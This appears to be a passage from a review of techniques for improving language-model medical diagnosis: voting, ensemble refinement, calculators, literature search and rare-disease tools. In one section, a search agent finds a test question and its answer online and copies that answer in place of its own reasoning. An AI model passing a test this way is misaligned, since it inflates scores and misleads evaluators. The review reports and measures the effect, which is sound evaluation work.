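$$P(\text{vote right}) = \sum_{k=(N+1)/2}^{N} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

| Chance that one sample is right | Five votes | Eleven votes |
|---|---|---|
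| 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 60% | 68% | 75% |
| 40% | 32% | 25% |
| 30% | 16% | 8% |

Voting makes a model more likely to give the answer it already favours in each case, whether that answer is right or wrong, so its average accuracy is a poor guide to whether voting will help. For example, a model might have a 90% chance of diagnosing each typical case correctly on any run, and a 30% chance for each atypical case. If a hospital sees equal numbers of both, a single sample is right 60% of the time on average. Five votes would raise accuracy to 68% if every case had a 60% chance, but here they lower it to about 58%, because the typical cases had little room to improve and the atypical ones got much worse. Accuracy falls to 54% with eleven votes and approaches 50% with a very large number, because the right answer is the model's most common one in only half the cases.

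*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes the same limit. As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the answer the model is most likely to produce, and accuracy levels off at how often that answer is correct.

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) sampled at least 64 answers from each of two small models on each of 198 graduate-level science questions. A 64-sample vote was less likely to be right than a single sample on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained up to 70 percentage points.

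When a model usually gets a question wrong, a single sample may still be right by luck, and voting removes that chance. This is less alarming than it sounds, because nobody would want to rely on lucky guesses for a patient. The questions also weren't medical, and stronger models would usually get fewer of them wrong. Still, the result means that a small average gain can hide losses on many individual cases.

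### More than two possible answers

Most diagnoses have many wrong alternatives, and the right one only has to get more votes than each of them. If each sample has a 40% chance of being right and all the wrong samples name the same disease, a vote of five is right 32% of the time. If instead no two wrong samples agree, two right samples are enough to win, and the vote is right about 71% of the time (with ties broken at random). *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that even an answer in only 20% of samples can win if the others are all different.

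*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives a more extreme example from a set of saved responses, 12 of them wrong. Voting accuracy is 20.5% if the wrong responses all give the same answer and 97.8% if they all differ. These figures fit a set of 20 responses with nine votes drawn at a time. To show how well voting would have worked, a study therefore has to record which wrong answers the model gave as well as how often it was right.

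Wrong diagnoses probably cluster on particular answers. When a patient has a rare disease that looks like a common one, many samples are likely to name the common one, and a second opinion matters most for these patients. Exam writers also choose plausible wrong options, which could concentrate the errors in a similar way.

### Med-PaLM and ensemble refinement

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* reported the first large medical test of self-consistency, in which Flan-PaLM answered each question 11 times with chain-of-thought prompting. Five months later, *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (Singhal, Tu and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 votes per question on Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google, and added a method called ensemble refinement.

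Ensemble refinement starts like self-consistency, with 11 sampled explanations and answers. The program then puts all 11 responses back into the prompt, and the model writes a new explanation and answer. The program repeats this step 33 times and takes a vote over the new answers. A well-argued answer that was in the minority among the first 11 can therefore win, which is impossible in a simple vote.

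| Model and method | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM, one chain of thought | 60.3% | 53.6% | 77.2% |
| Flan-PaLM, 11 votes | 67.6% | 57.6% | 75.2% |
| Med-PaLM 2, direct answering | 79.7% | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| Med-PaLM 2, 11 votes | 83.7% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Med-PaLM 2, ensemble refinement | 85.4% | 72.3% | 75.0% |

With Flan-PaLM, chain-of-thought prompting beat direct answering on both MedQA and MedMCQA only when voting was added. The loss on PubMedQA could be chance, since it is only two points on a small question set.

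The Med-PaLM 2 results are harder to interpret because they don't include a score for a single chain of thought. The four-point gain on MedQA could come from the reasoning, the vote or both. Ensemble refinement added another 1.7 points, or about 22 questions, but it used 44 responses per question instead of 11. A fair test would compare it with a simple vote over 44 responses.

### What more votes add in newer models

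In Medprompt, voting across shuffled options added about two points to GPT-4's MedQA score. Huang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *O1 Replication Journey*, tested ordinary voting on the same questions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 votes. With direct answering, Qwen2.5-72B went from 74.3% to 74.6%, a difference of four questions. This fits the argument that voting helps little when there is no reasoning to vary. With chain-of-thought prompting, its score rose from 79.6% to a peak of 80.4%, then fell to 79.8% with more votes. Two versions trained to write longer reasoning gained 1.3 and 1.5 points.

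Huang, Geng and colleagues suggest that more careful reasoning makes voting more useful. That may be true, but the differences are fewer than ten questions out of 1,273. *RAR²* (2025), which describes a medical system that looks up documents before answering, also reports that accuracy on MedQA and Medbullets tended to rise as the number of samples increased from one to eight.

The gains are similar on questions about medical images. In *MMedAgent-RL* (2025), Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 60.9% across five question sets. A majority vote over three outputs raised this to 62.0%, and self-consistency over varied reasoning traces to 63.0%. GPT-4o gained 1.6 points.

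*Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* reports a larger gain, but in only one of four models. The study used 94 cases with ultrasound images and compared each model's first answer with votes over 5 to 20 runs.

| Model | First answer | 5 votes | 10 votes | 15 votes | 20 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 48.9% | 52.1% | 55.3% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
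| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.5% | 74.5% | 73.4% | 72.3% | 72.3% |

Claude's gain was statistically significant, and the changes in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-4o were not. But the gain is only six cases, and the baseline is a single random run. If that run was worse than usual, voting would appear to help more than it did. The average accuracy of all 20 runs would be a fairer baseline.

Newer models may gain less because they make fewer random errors, so a larger share of their errors recurs in every sample. A model can also compare several diagnoses within one long reasoning trace, which partly replaces voting. Neither explanation is complete, since o1-preview reasons at length and still gained from option-shuffle voting on every question set that Nori and colleagues tried.

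### Shuffling the options

Option-shuffle voting, the last step of Medprompt, addresses a model's preference for options in certain positions. The program asks the same question with the options in different orders, translates each chosen letter back to the option it stood for, and counts the votes. If the model can identify the correct answer, it chooses that option wherever it appears, whereas a preference for position A spreads its votes across different options. This works even at temperature zero because the changed order supplies the variation.

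MedGemma is a good candidate for this method because of its strong bias toward option A. Sadanandan and Behzadan ran its four-billion-parameter version on 1,000 MedMCQA questions with the answer options in four different orders. The vote scored 49.0%, while the individual orders averaged 45.1%. This gain of almost four points is a fair estimate of what voting adds to an arbitrary order. With the original order, the model scored 47.6% on the full question set, and the vote's 1.4-point lead over that score is small enough to be chance.

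In a separate experiment, reordering the answer options changed MedGemma's answer 59.1% of the time. For example, on a question about which of four arteries in the nose did not come from the external carotid, the model correctly chose option B, the anterior ethmoidal artery. When that artery moved to option A, the model still chose B, which was now wrong.

The accuracy figures from that experiment don't fit the voting result. Accuracy falls to 27.3% when the options are shuffled and to 20.2% when each option moves along by one place, compared with an average of 45.1% in the voting test. The 20.2% is also below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The scoring program may have sometimes compared the new answers with the old letters. The published details aren't enough to confirm this, but such a mistake could have distorted the 59.1% too. Other evidence, including MedGemma's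 tendency to choose A, supports the claim that it is sensitive to order, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also list self-consistency among the methods they evaluated, sampling chain-of-thought responses at a temperature of 0.7, but they give no score for it. Their study therefore doesn't show whether voting would have restored the accuracy that MedGemma lost with chain-of-thought prompting.

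### Voting on free-text diagnoses

Votes are easy to count when a question has four lettered options, but a doctor diagnosing a patient has no such list. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that self-consistency needs a fixed set of answers, or at least some way to decide whether two answers agree. Suppose five samples name "pulmonary embolism", "acute PE", "saddle pulmonary embolus", "heart failure" and "heart failure". A program that compares the exact words returns heart failure, with two votes. The first three answers all describe a clot in the lung, so a program that groups them together returns pulmonary embolism, by three votes to two.

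*Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* (2024) merges diagnosis names by removing punctuation, small words such as "of", and common terms such as "syndrome" and "disorder". This handles differences in spelling and style, but it can't match synonyms such as "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as a medical dictionary can. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (2026) translates each name into an identifier from OMIM, a catalogue of genetic conditions.

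Another method is to have a language model judge whether two diagnoses match. The instructions in *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) count as matches synonyms, misspellings, and pairs in which one diagnosis is a more specific form or a stage of the other. These rules suit their original purpose, comparing a model's diagnosis with a doctor's, but they cause problems in a vote because "pneumonia" matches both "viral pneumonia" and "bacterial pneumonia", while those two don't match each other and need different treatment. Whoever runs the vote has to choose a level of detail before counting, and that choice can change which diagnosis wins.

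A differential diagnosis adds another difficulty, because each sample is a ranked list. The usual solution is to score every position and add up the scores. *Combining Insights From Multiple Large Language Models Improves Diagnostic Accuracy* gives 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Three samples for the breathless patient might look like this:

| Sample | First | Second | Third |
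|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pulmonary embolism | Pneumonia | Heart failure |
| 2 | Pneumonia | Pulmonary embolism | Asthma |
| 3 | Heart failure | Pulmonary embolism | Pneumonia |

Counting only first places gives a three-way tie. With the position scores, pulmonary embolism gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 2 points, pneumonia 1.83, heart failure 1.33 and asthma 0.33. Pulmonary embolism wins because it ranks first or second on every list.

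*Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* uses a more general score, in which a constant κ controls how much the top places matter:

$$\text{score}(d) = \frac{1}{\kappa + \text{rank}(d)}$$

A disease that isn't on the list scores zero. With κ = 0, first place is worth twice as much as second. With κ = 60, it is worth less than 2% more, so appearing on many lists matters much more than appearing near the top. Both papers use these scores to combine different systems, not repeated samples from one model. The same calculation works for repeated samples, but different systems are less likely to share mistakes, so any gain from combining them may be larger.

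Sometimes a broader list of diagnoses is a better goal than a consensus. If one sample in ten mentions a dangerous but treatable disease, a vote will discard it, while a physician might want to rule it out. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) measures this breadth on 302 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases. On each attempt, the model lists up to seven diagnoses and translates them into standard medical concepts. The score is the share of an expert's differential that the model recovers across all its attempts, so rewording an earlier diagnosis doesn't raise it. A separate measure, the share of submitted diagnoses that are on the expert's list, shows whether the model is listing diagnoses indiscriminately.

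### Other ways to use several answers

Researchers also use extra responses without taking a vote. In best-of-N sampling, a program or a second model, often called a verifier, scores each response, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes this from weighted voting, in which the system adds up the scores of all responses that share an answer.

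A good verifier can select a right answer that only one sample reached, but a single bad response with a high score can make the system choose wrongly. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) found this problem with a score based on the model's internal activity. The score rewarded elaborate responses whether or not they were right, and results got worse as the number of samples grew because there were more outliers to choose from. For a vote to go wrong, several samples would have to make the same mistake. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found that majority voting generally beat best-of-N and repeated revision on mathematics and science tests, although it ran the revision methods only once.

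In self-checking, a model usually writes a single answer and then criticises or revises it, as in Sarma and colleagues' psychiatric check. In a debate, several copies of a model, or several different models, criticise one another's answers. *Do Mixed-Vendor Multi-Agent LLMs Improve Clinical Diagnosis?* (2026) has models play doctors who argue over a case while a supervisor presses them to agree on five diagnoses. Models in a debate can correct one another's errors, but they can also copy them. Voting allows neither, because the model writes each sample without seeing the others.

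All of these methods can overrule a majority, and *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) proposes counting rescues and regressions separately. A rescue replaces a wrong answer with a right one, and a regression replaces a right answer with a wrong one. A method with ten rescues and eight regressions has the same net gain as one with two rescues and no regressions, but it misdiagnoses eight patients whom a simple vote would have diagnosed correctly.

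### Agreement as a sign of confidence

The share of samples that agree can also serve as a measure of confidence. If nine samples out of ten name the same disease, the answer is probably more reliable than if the samples are split among five diseases. A useful confidence measure needs both discrimination, meaning that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, and calibration, meaning that answers with 90% confidence, for example, are right about 90% of the time.

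*Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (2024) notes that Savage and colleagues had already identified agreement between samples as a possible measure of uncertainty, but had tested it on questions rather than real health records. Earlier work also gave some evidence that agreement separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Flan-PaLM answered each MedQA question 41 times. When the program withheld the 45% of answers with the least agreement, accuracy on the rest was 82.5%. If overall accuracy was about the same as with 11 votes, only around half of the withheld answers would have been right.

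*The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models* examined majority votes among five sampled answers to each of 7,200 four-option questions, counted across several models. The five samples contained an average of 2.25 different options when the majority was right and 2.91 when it was wrong. If both counts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen right answer would show less disagreement than a randomly chosen wrong one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But all five samples agreed for only 15.3% of the right answers, so accepting only unanimous votes would reject most of them.

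A stricter rule worked well in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*. The system ran each case several times, measured how similar the outputs were in meaning, and referred the case to a clinician when similarity was low.

| Runs per case | Cases the system kept | Accuracy on those cases | Wrong diagnoses among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.7% | 97.5% | 7 |
| 5 | 49.4% | 98.9% | 3 |
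| 10 | 46.3% | 99.6% | 1 |

These numbers are impressive, but the rows differ by only a few errors, and the cases the system kept may be ones a clinician would have found easy. The threshold also depends on the tool that measures similarity. At a slightly lower threshold, one tool kept 73.9% of cases and another 62.6%, but accuracy was no higher with the tool that kept more. A hospital would need to set its own threshold using local cases with known diagnoses.

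Good discrimination doesn't guarantee good calibration. In the imaginary hospital with typical and atypical cases, all five samples agree in about 38% of cases, and those unanimous answers are right 78% of the time, compared with 60% for a single sample. Unanimity is still far from near certainty, because more than one in five of these answers is wrong, almost always for an atypical patient.

Real models show the same weakness on hard questions. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* used agreement between samples to estimate the confidence of several models, including o1, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1, on problems designed so that familiar patterns would fail. All were overconfident, especially the smaller ones. In Bahuguna's science test, Qwen's most common answer was right only 52.5% of the time on the questions where its samples agreed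 most. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time on such questions, less often than on those where its samples agreed least.

Agreement is also a poor way to choose between models, because a model may consistently give the same wrong answer. In *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, a study of heart tracings, the model with the most consistent answers was the least accurate overall, and the most accurate model was the least consistent. This doesn't rule out using agreement to compare cases within one model.

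It also matters whether the program compares wording or final diagnoses. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* reused GPT-4's answers to the licensing cases from Savage and colleagues' prompt study. For four of the five prompts, repeatability was no higher for right diagnoses than for wrong ones. But the study measured consistency partly through the model's choice of tokens, and two responses can reach the same diagnosis in different words, so the result is weak evidence against counting final answers.

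An alternative that takes less computation than sampling several answers is to ask the model how confident it is. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* found that self-reported confidence was imperfect even in newer models. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration because it was overconfident, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked third for accuracy and first for calibration.

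Neither method can reliably expose an error that affects every sample. If a hospital note wrongly records an old clot as a new one, the model starts from that mistake on every run, and all ten samples may agree on the wrong diagnosis. The same can happen if the model has learned a false fact about a disease. Disagreement among the samples gives a clinician good reason to look again, but finding an error they all share takes information from outside the model.

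## Looking things up and calculating: retrieval, search and calculators

A search engine can supply a fact the model never learned, and a calculator can do arithmetic the model does badly. In tests on the same questions, these tools have often raised scores by ten points or more, which is more than prompting or voting usually adds. But the gains were largest where the model lacked a fact or a formula, and some came from searches that turned up the test question and its answer online.

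### The tool-use loop

In tool use, the model writes some reasoning, requests a tool, reads the result and continues. This pattern is often called ReAct, after a 2022 paper by Yao and colleagues. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, write one run of the loop as:

$$\mathcal{H}_T = \{q, (\tau_0, a_0, o_0), \dots, (\tau_T, a_T)\}$$

Here *q* is the question, $\tau_t$ is the reasoning at step *t*, $a_t$ is an action such as a search, and $o_t$ is what the tool returns. The last action is the answer. The model only writes the request, and an ordinary program carries it out and adds the result to the prompt.

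Suppose a patient with a clot in the lung needs a blood thinner. The model requests a calculation of kidney function and gets a low result, 25 mL/min. It then searches for the right dose at that level, a request it couldn't have written without the first result.

In fixed retrieval, a program searches once, usually with the question itself as the query, and puts the documents it finds into the prompt before the model starts. This takes only one model call, but if the search misses a dosing guideline the model needs, the model can't search for it.

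Different tools make up for different weaknesses in the model. Literature and guideline searches supply missing knowledge, calculators do arithmetic, and specialised databases match a patient's symptoms and genes against thousands of rare diseases. Tools that order tests or query a patient's record supply new facts about the patient. Calling a tool and reading its result also gives the model more chances to reason, so a gain may come partly from the extra model calls.

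### Clinical calculators

Doctors use calculators for kidney function, drug doses and risk scores. The usual test of whether a model can do these calculations is *MedCalc-Bench* (Khandekar, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which pairs patient notes with 55 calculators. The model has to find the right values in the note, recall the formula and do the arithmetic.

Zhong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes*, gave the last two jobs to a program. One of their notes describes an 87-year-old man who is 163 cm tall and weighs 48 kg. His blood level of creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove, is 1.4 mg/dL. A small language model, Qwen3-8B, reads the note and fills in a form with these values. The program works out that the man's ideal weight is 59.6 kg, uses his actual weight because it is lower, and applies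 the Cockcroft–Gault formula for kidney function:

$$\frac{(140 - 87) \times 48}{72 \times 1.4} = 25.24 \text{ mL/min}$$

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had written the program beforehand from rules found online. It tested each calculator on eight solved cases and could revise it up to four times.

| How Qwen3-8B was used | Correct results |
|---|---|
| Direct answering | 14.0% |
| Chain-of-thought prompt | 31.6% |
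| One solved example | 62.7% |
| Calculator program | 83.7% |
| Fine-tuned, no program | 69.5% |
| Fine-tuned, calculator program | 86.7% |

Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the score, as expected for mathematics, but the program helped far more. Part of the program's gain may come from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model that supplied the formulas. Extra model calls can't explain the gain, because Qwen3-8B handles each note only once.

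Correct formulas seem to matter more than correct arithmetic. When GPT-5.5 wrote the calculators from memory and without testing the code, the fine-tuned system scored 73.3%, less than four points above the same model with no program. Looking up the rules and repairing the code added 13.5 points. Zhong and colleagues didn't test these two steps separately, and the repairs may also have matched the calculators to the benchmark's rounding and answer format.

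Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, found a similar gain without an elaborate system. Pasting the formula into the prompt raised the score of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range Chinese model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. Adding step-by-step guidance raised it by only half a point more. The formulas came from the benchmark's own code, so they also showed the model which version of each formula the benchmark used, a choice a hospital would also have to make.

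A correct calculator still gives a wrong result if its inputs are wrong. Of the 146 wrong answers from Zhong and colleagues' best system, 80 came from values that the model had misread or missed. One patient needed a HEART score, which estimates the risk of serious heart trouble in someone with chest pain. The note recorded that he took atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, but the model didn't infer that he had high cholesterol. It therefore counted two risk factors instead of three, and his score came out as 4 instead of 5. The model got 97.5% of the inputs right, but a calculator needs about six on average, so if the errors were independent, around 14% of notes would have at least one wrong input.

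The other 66 errors came from the calculators. One searched drug names for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", so it mistook hydrocortisone for cortisone and gave an equivalent dose of 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg. Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators, including a misspelled word that removed the points for liver disease from every patient who had it. Repeating the calculation and voting won't expose such errors.

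A model can also fail to use a tool it needs. Krohn-Grimberghe gave two GLM models access to Python but didn't tell them to use it. Without the formulas, the older model scored 51.9% and the newer one 36.0%, possibly because the older one sometimes ran the calculation in Python. This is a guess, since the two models ran in different software and the newer one answered only a quarter of the questions. Developers can also train a model to use its tools. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) describes Deep-DxSearch, which learned through reinforcement learning when to search and match cases. Its developers still want stricter checks before it ends a case.

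### Searching the medical literature

Buckley, Conci and colleagues built Dr. CaBot, which they describe in *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025). The system usually runs OpenAI's o3 model in a search loop and has access to 1.6 million abstracts from leading clinical journals. In one test, it receives a sentence from a published case with the citation removed and has to find the source. The sentence might, for example, give the rise in the hormone gastrin that indicates a certain kind of tumour.

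CaBot writes a query, and a program converts it into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program compares the query's embedding with the stored embedding of every abstract and returns the five closest abstracts. CaBot reads them and can search again, up to five times in this test, before listing ten papers. The right paper was on the list for 54% of 659 claims, compared with 27% for o3 without search.

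It is much less clear that the searches improved diagnosis. CaBot answered 81% of all text questions correctly and o3 answered 76%, but these totals include the citation test, in which CaBot found about 178 more citations than o3. Since the totals cover only a few thousand questions, this could account for most or all of the five-point difference. For full cases, CaBot also receives expert discussions of two similar patients, so even a clear gain in diagnosis might not have come from search. Buckley and colleagues did remove each test case's own abstract from the database, so CaBot couldn't find it there.

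Buckley and colleagues also tested CaBot, with the newer GPT-5.4, on referral letters for 72 patients whose doctors had been unable to diagnose them. Its first choice matched the eventual or suspected diagnosis in 35 cases (49%), but some of the letters already mentioned that diagnosis. In a set of 26 letters that didn't, CaBot's first choice was right for six (23%). The team doesn't report results without search for these patients, so this test doesn't show how much search contributed.

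### Why search helps recall most

Wang, Zhang and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running Alibaba's Tongyi Deep Research, a model trained to search the web, with search on and off. The table compares their results with the share of questions that Thapa and colleagues classed as mainly reasoning.

| Question set | Mainly reasoning | Search off | Search on | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
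| Medbullets | 97.7% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 11% |
| MedXpertQA | 68.3% | 28.5% | 40.6% | 17% |
| MedQA | 65.4% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 21% |
| MedMCQA | 8.5% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 54% |

The last column shows the net fall in wrong answers, to allow for scores that had little room to rise. Search helped more on question sets that depend less on reasoning. The two sources did not use exactly the same questions. Wang, Zhang and colleagues left out the shortest half of the MedMCQA questions because those often need only recall, so the share of reasoning questions in their set is probably above 8.5%. They also used a version of Medbullets with five answer options instead of four.

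Extra model calls could explain some of the smaller gains. With search on, the model averaged about seven steps per question on MedQA and 16 on MedMCQA. Voting over many samples, which also uses extra calls, has recently added about two points or less. Extra calls might therefore explain the gain on MedQA, but they are unlikely to explain gains of 12 and 15 points.

Search is likely to help more with questions of fact than with diagnosis. If a question depends on one fact, such as the antidote to a poison, that fact is probably on a web page and one good search can find it. But no page describes the patient in a diagnostic case. A search for breathlessness and a fast heartbeat will return pages about pneumonia, heart failure and pulmonary embolism, and the model still has to decide which fits best. Similarly, a model using Bayes' rule can easily look up a test's sensitivity and specificity,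 but it has to judge the patient's findings to estimate the chance of disease before the test.

A search also depends on the model's earlier reasoning. If the model never considers a rare disease, it may not search for it. If it has settled on the wrong diagnosis, it may look only for pages that support that diagnosis.

### When search finds the test question

Many websites reproduce MedMCQA questions with their answers. In one example from Wang, Zhang and colleagues, Tongyi Deep Research found the answer to its test question on the homework site Chegg, abandoned its own reasoning and copied that answer. They call this search-time contamination. Unlike contamination from training data, it can affect a model that never saw the question in training, because the model can find the answer during the test.

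Another language model checked whether the pages contained both the question and its answer. They did for about 24% of the MedMCQA questions, but for only about 3% in MedQA and Medbullets and under 1% in MedXpertQA. Google's Gemini Deep Research also opened pages containing both for 60 of 100 MedQA questions.

On MedMCQA, Tongyi Deep Research got about 97% of the questions right when it found the answer online, and about 84% of the others. If it would also have got 84% of the contaminated questions right without finding the answers, contamination raised the overall score by roughly three points. If search would not otherwise have helped on those questions, contamination raised the score by roughly six. Most of the 15-point gain therefore seems genuine, and even without those six points, search removed a larger share of errors on MedMCQA than on the other sets. However, the contamination check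 can miss pages, and on Medbullets it found only 83% of the contaminated pages that human reviewers identified.

The 12-point gain on MedXpertQA is better evidence that search helps with hard questions, because contamination was rare there. Published diagnostic cases carry the same risk as exam questions, since a distinctive combination of symptoms can lead a search engine to the original case report. Researchers can rule this out by blocking the source, as Buckley and colleagues did, or by using unpublished cases.

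### When a passage makes the answer worse

Retrieved text can also mislead a model. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested the small version of MedGemma on PubMedQA, where the model reads a research paper's abstract and answers the paper's question with yes, no or maybe. They varied how much of the abstract the model received.

| Text supplied | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full abstract | 45.8% |
| Half the abstract ("back-truncated") | 44.5% |
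| Results sentences only | 41.9% |
| No abstract | 34.5% |
| Background sentences only | 28.9% |
| Half the abstract ("front-truncated") | 13.8% |

One paper reports that removing the first half of the abstract cut the model's accuracy to 13.8%, far below the 34.5% it scored with no abstract. The paper concludes that the model needs the opening for orientation, and advises developers to shorten retrieved passages from the end.

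But the paper's results table reverses the two conditions, with the model scoring 13.8% when given the first half of the words and 44.5% when given the last half. The table's version is more plausible, because results usually come near the end of an abstract, and the model scored much higher with the results sentences alone than with the background sentences. If the table is right, the advice is backwards, and cutting passages from the end would remove the part that matters most.

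A score of 13.8% is also well below the 33% expected from random guessing. The model may have often answered "maybe" when it saw a study's background but not its findings, which would be sensible but is correct for only about one PubMedQA question in nine. The experiment may have had other problems too, since InstructGPT scored 73.2% on PubMedQA in 2022 and MedGemma scored only 45.8% with the full abstract. But the larger MedGemma also did worse with the same half of the abstract (23.4%) than with no abstract (31.0%), so an incomplete passage can be worse than none, at least for these models.

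A false passage could do more harm, because the model may use it in place of its own correct answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan cite a 2024 study, *ClashEval*, as finding that incorrect retrieved text can mislead models.

### Matching symptoms to rare diseases

Lookup is well suited to rare diseases, because there are more than 7,000 of them and most doctors will never see most of them. A patient's genetic test can also reveal hundreds of variants that might be responsible. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a 2026 meta-analysis, describes programs such as Exomiser, which developers built to compare symptoms and variants with known diseases. These programs don't need a language model. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues found that the older programs still did better than language models (*Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the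 diagnostic accuracy…*, 2026). Several members of that team helped develop Exomiser.

A language model can also use these programs as tools. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called DeepRare that does this. In one example, the patient is a woman with breathlessness, a dry cough and repeated chest infections, whose tests show inflamed blood vessels and unusual proteins in her blood. DeepRare first translates her findings into codes from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of abnormalities, so "Recurrent respiratory infections" becomes HP:0002205. It discards any finding that doesn't closely match a standard term.

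DeepRare then compares her codes with those of patients whose diagnoses are known. It reranks the 50 closest matches with a second program and has a small language model remove the irrelevant ones. It also searches the web and medical databases, and runs two older matching programs that each suggest five diseases. The main model uses all this to list possible diseases, looks up each one and rules out those that don't fit. If none are left, it starts again with a wider search.

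GPT-4o ranked the correct disease first in 25.6% of cases by itself and in 54.7% when used within DeepRare, averaged over five public datasets. The gain is very large, but DeepRare also calls the model many more times. In a test on 40 cases, Zhao and colleagues report improvements of 40% from matching similar patients, 62% from web search and 64% from self-reflection, compared with 70% for the whole system. The parts clearly overlap, and self-reflection includes further searches, so the test can't separate the effect of the tools from that of the extra reasoning.

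Another concern is that DeepRare's database of solved cases could include patients from the test set. Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* that on LIRICAL, a set of 370 published cases, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first in 39.5% of cases without the database and 51.6% to 56.0% with it. When Zhao and colleagues searched the dataset that a test case came from, they left that case out. But the database also contains almost 70,000 cases from published reports, which could include a second copy of the same patient.

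Cases from hospital records are harder to find online than published cases. On rare-disease cases from the MIMIC-IV hospital records, DeepRare ranked the correct disease first 29% of the time, compared with 14% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on. The two systems use different models, but the result suggests that DeepRare's advantage doesn't depend entirely on finding published cases.

DeepRare also runs Exomiser when genetic data are available. In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Zhao and colleagues report that DeepRare ranked the correct disease first for 69.1% of 168 patients with genetic data, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser alone. So the language model and its other tools can improve on a specialised program's results as well as benefit from them.

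Nguyen and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the tools. They tested GPT-5.4 in four setups on LIRICAL and on two sets from the PhenoPacket Store, another collection of rare-disease cases. They started with a basic prompt, switched to a better one, then added access to medical databases and literature, and finally added a written diagnostic procedure developed with clinicians.

| Correct disease ranked first | Basic prompt | Better prompt | With databases | With procedure |
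|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIRICAL (370 cases) | 34.3% | 36.8% | 44.9% | 55.9% |
| PhenoPacket Store, main extension (573 cases) | 10.1% | 10.1% | 48.7% | 56.4% |
| PhenoPacket Store, poorly indexed diseases (150 cases) | 6.0% | 4.7% | 30.7% | 60.7% |

For diseases the model had little knowledge of, access to databases helped a great deal, while a better prompt made almost no difference. This again fits the idea that lookup mainly supplies missing knowledge. The procedure then added 8 to 30 points, although the model already had access to the same sources. It instructs the model to build a case for and against each disease, search again if a group of symptoms remains unexplained, and compare its first choice with rarer diseases that fit more precisely. Some of that gain may come from the extra steps and better-designed tools, but the result suggests that diagnosis also depends on how the model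 uses the information it finds.

The gains were much smaller for patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US research programme for people whose doctors could not diagnose them. Nguyen and colleagues adapted the procedure for these patients and tested it with GPT-5.3 on 515 of them. The full system ranked the correct disease first for 20.4%, compared with 16.7% for the model alone. The patients' symptoms were often unusual and their records incomplete, which makes matching harder. Published cases may also be easier because a database entry on a very rare disease may draw on the same case report as the test.

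## Choosing questions and tests: sequential diagnosis

Databases and search engines help only after someone has examined the patient and written down the findings. In sequential diagnosis, the model starts with little information and has to ask questions and order tests itself. The main evidence on whether a technique improves this comes from Microsoft's orchestrator, a program that runs a model in several roles or steps and decides what happens next. On 304 difficult published cases, the orchestrator raised GPT-5's accuracy from 78.9% to 83.2% and cut the estimated cost of visits and tests by about a third. Accuracy rose much more for weaker models, but on emergency cases the orchestrator did little to improve GPT-5's accuracy or reduce costs.

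### Why requesting information is harder than reading it

In a complete case write-up, the choice of facts is a clue. If the write-up for a patient with weak legs includes a vitamin C level, the reader learns that somebody suspected scurvy, even before seeing the result. A model that has to request the test must think of scurvy without that hint.

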